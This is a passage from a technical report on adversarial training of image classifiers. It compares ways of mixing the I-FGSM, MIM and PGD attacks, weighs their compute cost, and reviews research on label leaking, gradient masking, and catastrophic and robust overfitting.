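A related method, multi steepest descent (MSD), compares the attacks at every step instead of at the end. As Lo and Patel describe it, MSD builds a single perturbation, at each step choosing the attack whose step gives the highest loss. If MSD were adapted to I-FGSM, MIM and PGD with equal step sizes, it would have only two candidate steps to compare, because I-FGSM and PGD differ only in their starting point.

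### Attacks in sequence

Training can also use one attack for some number of passes through the data, called epochs, and then move on to the next.

```
SEQUENCE
    for k = 1 … K:
        for each epoch in stage k:
            for each batch (x, y):
                δ ← attack k on the current model
                update θ to lower L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

In sequential training, stage k starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced and lowers the expected loss under attack k, so the whole run has no single objective. Nothing in a later stage protects what the model learned earlier, so the model may forget it. Wang and colleagues saw forgetting when they fine-tuned a model on one attack after another for three epochs each, though their attacks included simulated blur and fog as well as small pixel changes.

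They also derived a condition under which a second stage cannot undo the progress of the first. Let R be the average of the worst-case losses under the two attacks, ψ the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and λ the largest curvature of R. To a second-order approximation, R does not rise if the change in parameters satisfies

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}, \qquad \psi < 90^\circ .$$

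The gradients for I-FGSM, MIM and PGD should be nearly parallel, so cos ψ should be close to 1, where the permitted change is largest. This makes forgetting less likely with these three attacks than with blur and fog. However, the guarantee weakens late in training because ∇R approaches zero near a minimum, which reduces the permitted change.

Practitioners also use attacks in sequence to save computation. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a method that trains on a one-step attack and uses PGD when the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. The same paper also tried changing the perturbation budget during PGD training, with ε = 4/255 for the first 70 epochs and 8/255 afterwards, and found little benefit.

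Kurakin and colleagues tested the simplest sequence, clean images first and adversarial ones later. Delaying the adversarial images by up to 40,000 updates barely affected clean accuracy, but the longer delays reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to four percentage points. They chose a delay of 10,000 updates, mainly because several experiments could then start from the same partly trained model.

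### A fixed set computed in advance

The last recipe runs all the attacks once, on an existing model with parameters θ₀, and stores the results.

```
STORED EXAMPLES
    data ← all clean pairs (x, y)
    for each clean pair (x, y) and each k = 1 … K:
        add (x + attack k on the model θ₀, y) to data
    train a new model θ on data in the ordinary way
```

If δ̄ₖ is the stored perturbation and the weights w are the shares of each kind of image in the data, the objective is

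$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[w_0\, L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, L(\theta, x+\bar\delta_k, y)\Big].$$

Because δ̄ₖ stays fixed as θ changes, there is no inner maximisation, and every stored example is a transfer attack on the new model.

An advantage of stored examples from another model is that the model being trained cannot weaken them. Tramèr et al., in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that a model trained on its own adversarial examples can learn to make the attack produce weak perturbations instead of learning to resist strong ones. They added perturbations from other models to the training data to improve resistance to transfer attacks. This is a reason to combine stored examples with fresh ones, but not to do without fresh ones.

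### Counting the cost

Nearly all of the extra computation in adversarial training goes into gradients, so counting them gives a fair estimate of the computation required. The table shows the number of gradients per clean image per epoch, with ten steps per attack unless otherwise noted.

| Recipe | Attack gradients | Training gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Random choice, batch division or sequence | 10 | 1 | 11 |
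| AVG with three attacks | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| MAX with three attacks | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| PGD alone, 30 steps | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| PGD alone, worst of three starts | 30 | 1 | 31 |

MAX and the version of PGD with three starts also need three loss evaluations per image to find the worst result. These take less compute than gradients because they don't require backpropagation. Training on stored examples takes 30 attack gradients per image for the whole run, compared with 3,000 for AVG over 100 epochs.

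If I-FGSM and MIM use the same step size, they can share their first two gradients, which reduces the number of attack gradients for AVG and MAX from 30 to 28.

Measured times roughly follow these counts. Catal and Günther timed several toolkits on a pass over the CIFAR-10 training set. In AdverTorch, FGSM took 0.19 minutes and 20-step PGD took 3.63, about 19 times as long for 20 times as many gradients. In their own toolkit, PGD took only about nine times as long as FGSM, probably because fixed overheads slowed FGSM. Wang and colleagues trained with 21 attacks of many kinds. Training took about 2,390 seconds with one randomly chosen attack per update and 47,240 seconds with AVG, nearly 20 times as long. Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost identical, at 51.4% with random choice and 51.5% with AVG.

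A fair comparison gives each method the same number of attack gradients. If AVG with three ten-step attacks beats ordinary ten-step PGD, the reason may be the variety of attacks or the three times as much searching. A fair baseline uses 30 attack gradients on PGD alone, either in one 30-step run or in three ten-step runs from different random starts. For AVG, the closest control trains on the results of all three PGD runs, so that each update also includes three versions of each image. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) develops a single-attack method of this kind, which builds several sets of starting perturbations for each batch and then selects among the resulting examples.

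Ordinary ten-step PGD is a simpler alternative to random choice and batch division, and it takes the same amount of compute. Random choice and batch division can also be compared with AVG at equal compute if they get about three times as many updates.

### When one attack is weaker than the others

Suppose I-FGSM fails on an image, leaving the loss at 0.1, while MIM raises it to 2.2 and PGD to 2.5. AVG then trains on the mean loss, 1.6, and MAX on the largest, 2.5.

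The effect on training depends on the gradients of these losses. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the true label's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. It is about 0.10 for the I-FGSM copy, 0.89 for MIM and 0.92 for PGD. The I-FGSM copy therefore hardly affects the update, much like an easy clean image, even though it has a third of the weight in AVG. The average over the three copies is 0.64, so training pushes the model less towards resisting attacks than PGD alone would. This may improve accuracy on clean images, which could make adding a weak attack look useful when the gain comes from weaker adversarial training.

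Random choice uses the weak attack on a third of the batches over time, and batch division uses it on a third of every batch. Adjustable probabilities can reduce this waste. E-AT, which Wang and colleagues compared with their own method, favours attacks against which the model does worse, so it draws a weak attack less often.

MAX uses the weak attack's example only on images where that attack finds the highest loss. The weak attack therefore doesn't make training easier, but it still uses ten gradients per image. If PGD finds the highest loss on every image, MAX is the same as PGD training but takes nearly three times as much computation. Recording how often each attack finds the highest loss would show whether this is happening and add little computation, since MAX already calculates those losses.

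When attacks are used in sequence, the weak attack works as a warm-up if it comes first, but if it comes last, the model finishes training on easy examples. When examples are generated in advance and stored, the weak attack's share of the data stays fixed. Its strength against the model used to generate the examples is also a poor predictor of its strength against the model being trained, as the transfer results for I-FGSM and MIM show.

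### The share of clean examples

Any of these recipes can keep some clean images in training. Kurakin and colleagues controlled their influence with a weighted loss. For a batch of m images, of which k are adversarial,

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\Big).$$

They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so each adversarial image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. The adversarial half of each batch carried 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight. Wang and colleagues used a similar loss but gave 8/9 of the weight to adversarial images.

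Kurakin and colleagues also varied k, using a one-step attack that moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under that attack with ε = 16.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch gave most of the benefit, and going beyond 16 mainly lowered clean accuracy. But these figures are a poor guide for I-FGSM, MIM and PGD, because the training gave no protection against iterative attacks. Under I-FGSM at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network had 23.2% accuracy, slightly less than an ordinary one. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative examples instead, the network gained no robustness and lost a significant amount of clean accuracy.

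Adding attacks can unintentionally reduce the share of clean images in a batch. A batch with one clean copy and one PGD copy of each image is half clean. Adding I-FGSM and MIM copies with equal weight lowers that share to a quarter. A comparison between one attack and three should hold the total weight of clean images constant. Otherwise, it will mix the effect of the extra attacks with the effect of a smaller clean share.

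### Random budgets and numbers of steps

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. They therefore drew ε separately for each training image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16. About 72% of the images get an ε below 8.

This finding probably arises because Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks, which move almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so the model was not trained on smaller changes. In principle, a model that resists every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 also resists every perturbation allowed at ε = 4, because the larger budget includes the smaller one. I-FGSM, MIM and PGD can leave a pixel value anywhere within the budget, so training with them should need a random ε less. Drawing smaller budgets also uses part of the training on attacks weaker than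 the one the model must resist.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (*Divided We Fall*, 2025) randomised the budget for FGSM and the number of steps for PGD. Their classifier combines nine networks, and each training batch contains a clean, an FGSM and a PGD copy of every image. For FGSM, they draw ε from nine evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 0.09, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For PGD, they keep ε at 8/255 (about 0.031) and the step size at 2/255, and draw the number of steps from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Six of the nine FGSM budgets are larger than the PGD budget, so this mixture also widens the threat model.

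If the five step counts are equally likely, PGD needs 30 gradients per image on average. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to move a pixel value from one edge of the budget to the other, so the additional steps mostly refine the search. Meymani and Razavi-Far say randomisation is not strictly necessary but typically makes robustness slightly more stable. They did not test the different ranges separately.

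### Which recipes published systems use

Well-documented systems that train on exactly I-FGSM, MIM and PGD are hard to find. The closest documented systems mix other attacks, and the general toolkits let the user choose the attacks.

| System | Attacks | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Meymani and Razavi-Far | FGSM, PGD | AVG with a clean copy |
| Lo and Patel | PGD, rectangular stickers | AVG with a clean copy and separate normalisation layers |
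| Serrano and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, a frequency-based attack | stored examples |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | user's choice | fixed rotation by batch |
| AdvSecureNet | user's choice | random choice |
| MindArmour | user's choice | batch division |

*CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security classifiers, has separate modules for training on several attacks and for training on perturbations from several models. A paper that reports training on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD should state its recipe as well as its attack settings, because every recipe in the table fits that description.

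## The case for mixing: a model can overfit to its training attack

Adversarial training aims to make a model resist every perturbation within the budget, but training with a single attack covers only the perturbations that attack produces. If these share some regularity, the model can learn to handle that regularity and little else. Perturbations from several attacks should have less in common, so the model would have to learn a more general defense.

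Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, describe this as a sampling problem. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so its examples lie on the boundary of the allowed region and training includes no adversarial examples from the interior. They trained a network on clean images and examples from a variant of FGSM, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with ε = 0.1. The network had 88.8% accuracy under FGSM, 9.4% under MIM and 7.4% under an iterative attack with no random start, which they call PGD and this report calls I-FGSM.

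### Resistance to one-step attacks only

Kurakin and colleagues had found the same pattern on ImageNet two years earlier. Their training attack took one step towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. The iterative version of the same attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%.

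Training on the least-likely attack also made the network resistant to the other one-step attacks tested, so it had not overfitted to one formula. The important difference was between one-step and multi-step attacks, so a mixture of several one-step attacks would probably not have helped much.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, used an early mixture of one-step and iterative attacks. They trained on one-step examples from the current network and I-FGSM examples from a network that had already undergone adversarial training. The resulting network was more robust to iterative attacks but less robust to one-step attacks. The experiment is weak evidence for mixing algorithms, because the I-FGSM examples were transfer attacks and the method also added a loss term that pulls together the network's internal representations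 of clean and altered images.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM instead, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step least-likely | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label into the image. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding example made without it.

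A linear classifier with two classes shows how much a perturbation can reveal. Let the label y be +1 or −1, the score be w·x, and the loss be ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The gradient with respect to x is a positive number times −y w, so the FGSM perturbation is

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w).$$

Every image of one class receives the same pattern, and every image of the other class receives its negative. The linear classifier can't exploit this, since the pattern always moves its score away from the true label. A deep network is more flexible and can learn to identify the true label from the pattern.

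Label leaking is easy to prevent by computing the perturbation from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. The perturbation then contains no information about the true label beyond the model's own prediction. They also found no leaking with iterative attacks, presumably because the output of these attacks is more diverse and less predictable.

I-FGSM, MIM and PGD all normally use the true label, but because they are iterative, a mixture of the three has no known label leak. If they are added to FGSM training, however, the network might recognise FGSM's pattern whenever it appears and learn robustness only from the other examples. FGSM would then act as a weak attack in the mixture, because leaked examples have a low loss.

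### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr et al. gave a more general account of the failure of one-step training. Write M(θ) for the true inner maximum, averaged over the data, and G(θ) for the amount by which the attack falls short of it. Training then minimises

$$M(\theta) - G(\theta), \qquad G(\theta) \ge 0.$$

The model can make this small in two ways. It can become robust, which lowers M, or it can weaken the attack, which raises G. Tramèr et al. call the second kind of solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

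To see whether this had happened, they examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the loss found by the one-step attack with the loss found by an iterative attack, used as a proxy for the unknown maximum. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. (The paper's wording is "within 19% of the optimum", but the fall to 7% indicates a worse attack only if these figures are shares of the iterative attack's loss.) The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, leaving them almost perpendicular.

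The average gradient was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so training had not simply flattened the loss. Effective perturbations still existed, but the gradients led attacks away from them, which is called gradient masking.

Three further measurements support that reading:

- Perturbations computed on the trained network were weak even against a network with no defence. They gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3.
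- The trained network had a 26.6% error rate under the one-step attack with its own gradients, but 36.3% when the perturbations came from an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker who knows the parameters should do better than one who doesn't.
- A random step of half the budget before the gradient step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so close to the clean image the gradient was a worse guide than chance.

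The usual update treats the perturbation as constant, so it does not directly push the parameters toward values that make the attack fail. However, once the parameters reach such values, the training loss is low and further updates do little to move them away.

#### What a mixture could change

Each attack in a mixture has its own shortfall Gₖ. Under MAX, training minimises M minus the smallest shortfall on each image, so making one attack fail does not reduce the training loss while another still works. AVG and random choice also keep the loss high as long as some of the attacks succeed. This is the clearest way a mixture could help, and it requires attacks that fail in different places.

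I-FGSM, MIM and PGD can do so, at least in an invented example. Suppose the loss for one pixel has a slope of +1 within 0.5 of the original value and −3 everywhere else. The loss is highest at −8, but the slope at the original value points the other way. The table uses ε = 8, ten steps of 1 for the iterative attacks, and μ = 1 for MIM. It assumes that MIM's normalisation leaves the slopes in the same proportion.

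| Attack | Final change in the pixel | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +8 | −22 |
| I-FGSM | 0 | 0 |
| MIM | −8 | +22 |
| PGD, start below −0.5 | −8 | +22 |
| PGD, start above −0.5 | between −0.5 and +1.5 | below +22 |

FGSM follows the misleading slope to the worst possible choice. I-FGSM steps to +1, finds a negative slope, returns to 0 and repeats this until it runs out of steps. MIM makes the same first two moves, but its running total is then −2, which is enough to carry it through the bump. PGD escapes if its random start falls on the far side of the bump, which happens about 47% of the time.

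A model with this loss would look robust in I-FGSM training, but adding either MIM or PGD would reveal that it isn't. PGD alone would also reveal this within a few epochs because its starts are random. The example therefore supports pairing I-FGSM with another attack more than using all three. Real networks may also have bumps of other shapes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, although the networks with masked gradients from 2016 and 2017 had seemed to show that it could not work. In this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

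Small changes to FGSM determined whether the model overfit to the training attack. The table shows each variant's results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start, step of 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Clean start, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
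| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Wong and colleagues suggested that a lack of diversity was one cause. From a clean start, FGSM changes each value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may learn a boundary that is robust only at those values. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations did tend to lie further inside the budget than on a healthy network. This is probably the best direct evidence that variety protects a model.

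*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko, 2020) disputes the explanation. It argues that a random start does not prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. If ε = 8 and the gradient's sign does not depend on the starting point, a step of 8 from a random start changes a pixel value by 6 on average after clipping, and a step of 10 changes it by about 6.9. A step of 16 always reaches the edge of the allowed range, so it changes the value by 8, as it would from a clean start.

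Both explanations predict the results in the table, because the large step removes the variety in the size of the changes and also raises their average size. Andriushchenko's own remedy, GradAlign, penalises a network whose gradients point in different directions at different points within the budget. It made FGSM training work at larger budgets without adding any variety of attacks. The same paper also shows the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so the collapse doesn't require a deep network.

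#### Newer explanations

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the collapse as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the dataset, and reproduces it with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that an early sign of the collapse is that the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, as FGSM does in the pixel example. Penalizing changes in these abnormal examples prevented the collapse.

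In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that FGSM perturbations on a collapsed network contain a pattern for each class, much as in label leaking. One of their networks, trained with a random start at a budget of 16/255, ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. When they added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class, the network did not collapse and ended with 34.0% accuracy under the same PGD attack.

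That result favours the diversity explanation, although the variety came from changing one attack rather than adding others. It is not conclusive, because Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, which is surprising if each class has its own pattern. They attribute the overlap to a separate pathway in the network that dominates the gradients. Their main remedy penalises weights that deviate far from the average of their layer.

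Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested a network every 100 batches during training. Over one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which retained 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. The weights had drifted to the collapsed state without reaching a lower training loss, and the loss gave no signal to bring them back.

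Pan's fix resets the weights to their average when validation accuracy under PGD drops. It eliminated collapse in every run of a training method that otherwise collapsed half the time. It failed with plain FGSM training, where the drift eventually affects the average too.

#### Whether mixing would prevent the collapse

Including an iterative attack in the training loop should provide the missing training signal. Collapsed networks have close to 0% accuracy under PGD even on the training images, so occasional PGD batches would produce a large loss and push the weights away from collapse. One adequate iterative attack is enough for this. A run that uses only I-FGSM, MIM and PGD has no one-step attack to overfit to.

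The number of steps may matter more than the number of algorithms. As Pan's network collapsed, its accuracy under three-step PGD, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating it. Three attacks with few steps could all fail in the same way, and accuracy against a mixture of them would then be high during the collapse. *SORA* (2026) likewise describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in one-step training but not limited to it.

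### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described a slower problem that affects PGD training as well, which they called robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer usually doesn't reduce accuracy on new data. In adversarial training, they found that robust error on the training images keeps falling while robust error on the test images starts to rise, typically soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. The table gives the lowest robust test error during PGD training and the error at the end of training, both measured under PGD.

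| Dataset | Budget | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Running a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because in the latter case the model resists the attack on those images but fails on new images under the same attack. One-step training can lead to robust overfitting even without catastrophic overfitting. In one such run, robust test error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

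The most effective remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. When they held out 1,000 images to choose the stopping point, a smaller network had 46.9% robust error on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.7% at its best checkpoint. Explicit penalties on the weights and two forms of data augmentation did no better. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, which gave 40.2% robust error.

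More recent work offers several explanations. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to sharp loss landscapes and memorised examples, and lists weight averaging and early stopping as partial remedies. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes the problem to statistical error, the difference between a finite training set and the distribution it comes from. It proposes optimising for the worst case over distributions near the training data, with an added allowance for that error.

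Memorising the training set isn't always harmful. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer on artificial data in which one patch of each input carries a signal of length ‖μ‖ and the rest is noise. With enough data and a strong enough signal, they proved that training can bring the robust training loss close to zero while the robust test error stays below

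$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 \big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big).$$

Here τ is the budget, d the dimension of a patch, SNR the signal-to-noise ratio, and C a constant. The bound becomes useless as the budget approaches the length of the signal. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found a similar dependence on the budget in practice. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting was much milder with a budget of 2/255 than with 8/255.

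It is not obvious how mixing I-FGSM, MIM and PGD would prevent this overfitting. The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes an attack that finds the exact maximum, and even then, whether overfitting does harm depends on the data and the budget. A better search on the training images would give the model no information about unseen images. The extra perturbed copies might act as data augmentation, but the two stronger forms of augmentation that Rice and colleagues tried did not beat early stopping.

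A mixture could still appear to help because a weak attack under AVG has much the same effect as a smaller budget, and smaller budgets reduce robust overfitting. The choice of checkpoint can also mislead. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported lead had depended on an early checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 the best and final checkpoints differed by 8.2 percentage points, so a comparison of a mixture with PGD alone needs the same stopping rule for both.

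### How much of the evidence applies to iterative attacks

Most of the evidence for overfitting to an attack comes from one-step training, but I-FGSM, MIM and PGD are all iterative. Label leaking vanished when Kurakin et al. used an iterative attack. Tramèr et al. measured networks trained on one-step examples, and the collapses that Wong et al. reported also occurred in one-step training. In 2016 there was little evidence either way about iterative training, because Kurakin et al. had gained no robustness from it and suspected that it needed much larger models.

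In a more direct comparison, Song and colleagues also trained networks on ten-step PGD with a random start, then tested them with FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM.

| Dataset and budget | Training attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | FGSM variant | 88.8% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 78.7% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | FGSM variant | 52.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
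| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | PGD | 55.1% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | FGSM variant | 17.7% | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | PGD | 26.2% | 24.0% | 24.9% |

The networks trained on PGD had never seen I-FGSM or MIM examples, yet their accuracy under the two differed by less than one point on each dataset. If they had overfitted to PGD's procedure, at least one of these attacks should have done much more damage. Even the FGSM-trained networks showed no large gap at the smaller budget used for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The three test attacks could share a weakness, so the table can't rule out gradient masking. But it gives no sign that adding I-FGSM and MIM to PGD training would have closed a gap.

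Song and colleagues argued that one attack gives unrepresentative examples. They responded by adding loss terms that bring the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images closer together, rather than by adding more attacks. On CIFAR-10, these terms raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy under I-FGSM from 53.0% to 60.2%.

In theory, training can still reach the degenerate minimum with any attack that can miss the maximum, however many steps the attack takes. The risk is easiest to see when training on I-FGSM or MIM alone, because both start from the clean image and a misleading gradient there affects every example. A random start removes this fixed starting point and requires no extra gradient computations. It can be added to either attack without running a second algorithm.

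## The case for one strong attack: all three search for the same thing

PGD has the random start that I-FGSM and MIM lack. Mądry and colleagues argued that training against PGD alone is enough, because a classifier that resists PGD should also resist every other gradient-based attack. If so, adding I-FGSM and MIM to training uses more computation without making the model more robust. Their argument begins with an experiment on what PGD finds when it starts from many different points.

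### The restart experiment

In theory, the inner maximisation is intractable. The loss of a deep network can have a huge number of peaks within the budget, and a gradient method usually climbs one near its starting point. Some earlier researchers therefore replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters in practice. For a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

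For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with none far above the rest. In a smaller test with 20 runs per image, the loss rose at a similar rate from every start and levelled off after a few steps.

The runs nevertheless ended in very different places. The L2 distances between the endpoints were close to the expected distance between two random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°. In d dimensions, two random points are typically

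$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2d/3}$$

apart. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8 this is about 362, and the angle between two such points, seen from the clean image, is nearly always within about 2° of a right angle. So the endpoints differed from one another about as much as the random starts had.

The loss along the straight line between two endpoints suggests that these differences are more than noise left over from the starting points in pixels that hardly affect the loss. It fell by a constant factor in the middle of the line, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. If the endpoints had differed only in pixels that don't matter, the loss would have stayed level.

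Many different perturbations of an image therefore do almost equal damage, and PGD finds a new one nearly every time it runs. Over 100 epochs, PGD training can show the model 100 different perturbations of the same image, which weakens the argument that one attack gives too narrow a sample. I-FGSM adds only one starting point, the clean image, to those PGD already samples. Some of PGD's endpoints lay in directions opposed to the gradient at the clean image, whereas I-FGSM and MIM always take their first step along the sign of that gradient.

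The experiment also suggests that training doesn't have to find every local maximum of the loss. The adversarially trained network was trained with only one random start per image per epoch, but its final losses on test images were much lower than the ordinary network's across all the starting points.

### From PGD to every gradient-based attack

Since the peaks PGD found were all about equally high, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input would find much higher ones. They called an attacker limited to such methods a first-order adversary. They compared this limit on the attacker's method to cryptography, where a system commonly has to withstand only attackers with limited computing time. They argued that the limit is realistic because gradient methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning.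 They accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist, but expected them to be hard to find with gradient methods.

They then tested PGD-trained networks against other attacks. In the third row of the table, the attack uses PGD to maximise a different loss, proposed by Carlini and Wagner, which compares the true label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels.

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
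|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, longest search | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On both datasets, the longest PGD search lowered accuracy the most. These results fit the conjecture but are not a strong test of it, because every attack in the table is PGD or its one-step counterpart. The experiments by Song and colleagues are more relevant to mixing. Their PGD-trained networks had nearly the same accuracy under I-FGSM and MIM, neither of which was used in training.

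MIM's main advantage is that its perturbations transfer well, but this probably does not make it useful in training. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, a network's accuracy was about 14 points higher against PGD using gradients from an independently trained copy than against PGD using the network's own gradients. A better transfer attack would have to more than close that gap to be the greater threat. Mądry and colleagues also found that training on a stronger attack made networks more resistant to transferred perturbations in general, though their tests did not include MIM.

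#### What 100,000 restarts can establish

Suppose that a fraction q of random starts leads PGD to some unusually high peak. The chance that N independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}.$$

With N = 100,000, this chance falls below 5% once q exceeds about 0.003%. So for the images in the experiment, any much higher peak is probably reached from fewer than three in 100,000 starts. PGD would almost never find such a peak, either in an attack or during training.

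This bound applies only to PGD, because the starting points that lead to a given peak depend on the algorithm. MIM, for example, can pass through a dip that stops PGD. All 100,000 runs also used the same loss function and the same kind of step, so a weakness in either would have affected every run and left the results just as concentrated. *Uncovering Distortion Differences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two of AutoAttack's attacks as extensions of PGD that overcome failures caused by poor step sizes and the loss function. Attacks of this kind have since lowered the robust accuracy reported for many defences.

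Accuracy can also differ when the losses fall in a narrow range. On MNIST, the longest search in the table left accuracy about four points lower than a single run did. A slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary, so a more thorough search finds errors that one run misses. That improvement came from running more PGD, without a second algorithm.

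### What the average and the maximum guarantee

How a second attack affects training depends on how the recipe combines the losses. For one image and fixed parameters, the average of the losses that the attacks find is lower than the highest of them unless all the attacks find the same loss. The highest cannot exceed the true maximum, because every perturbation obeys the budget, and it falls short if no attack finds that maximum.

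To see whether a mixture improves on PGD, subtract PGD's loss from the average and from the highest loss:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_k - L_{\mathrm{PGD}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(L_k - L_{\mathrm{PGD}}\big), \qquad \max_k L_k - L_{\mathrm{PGD}} \ge 0.$$

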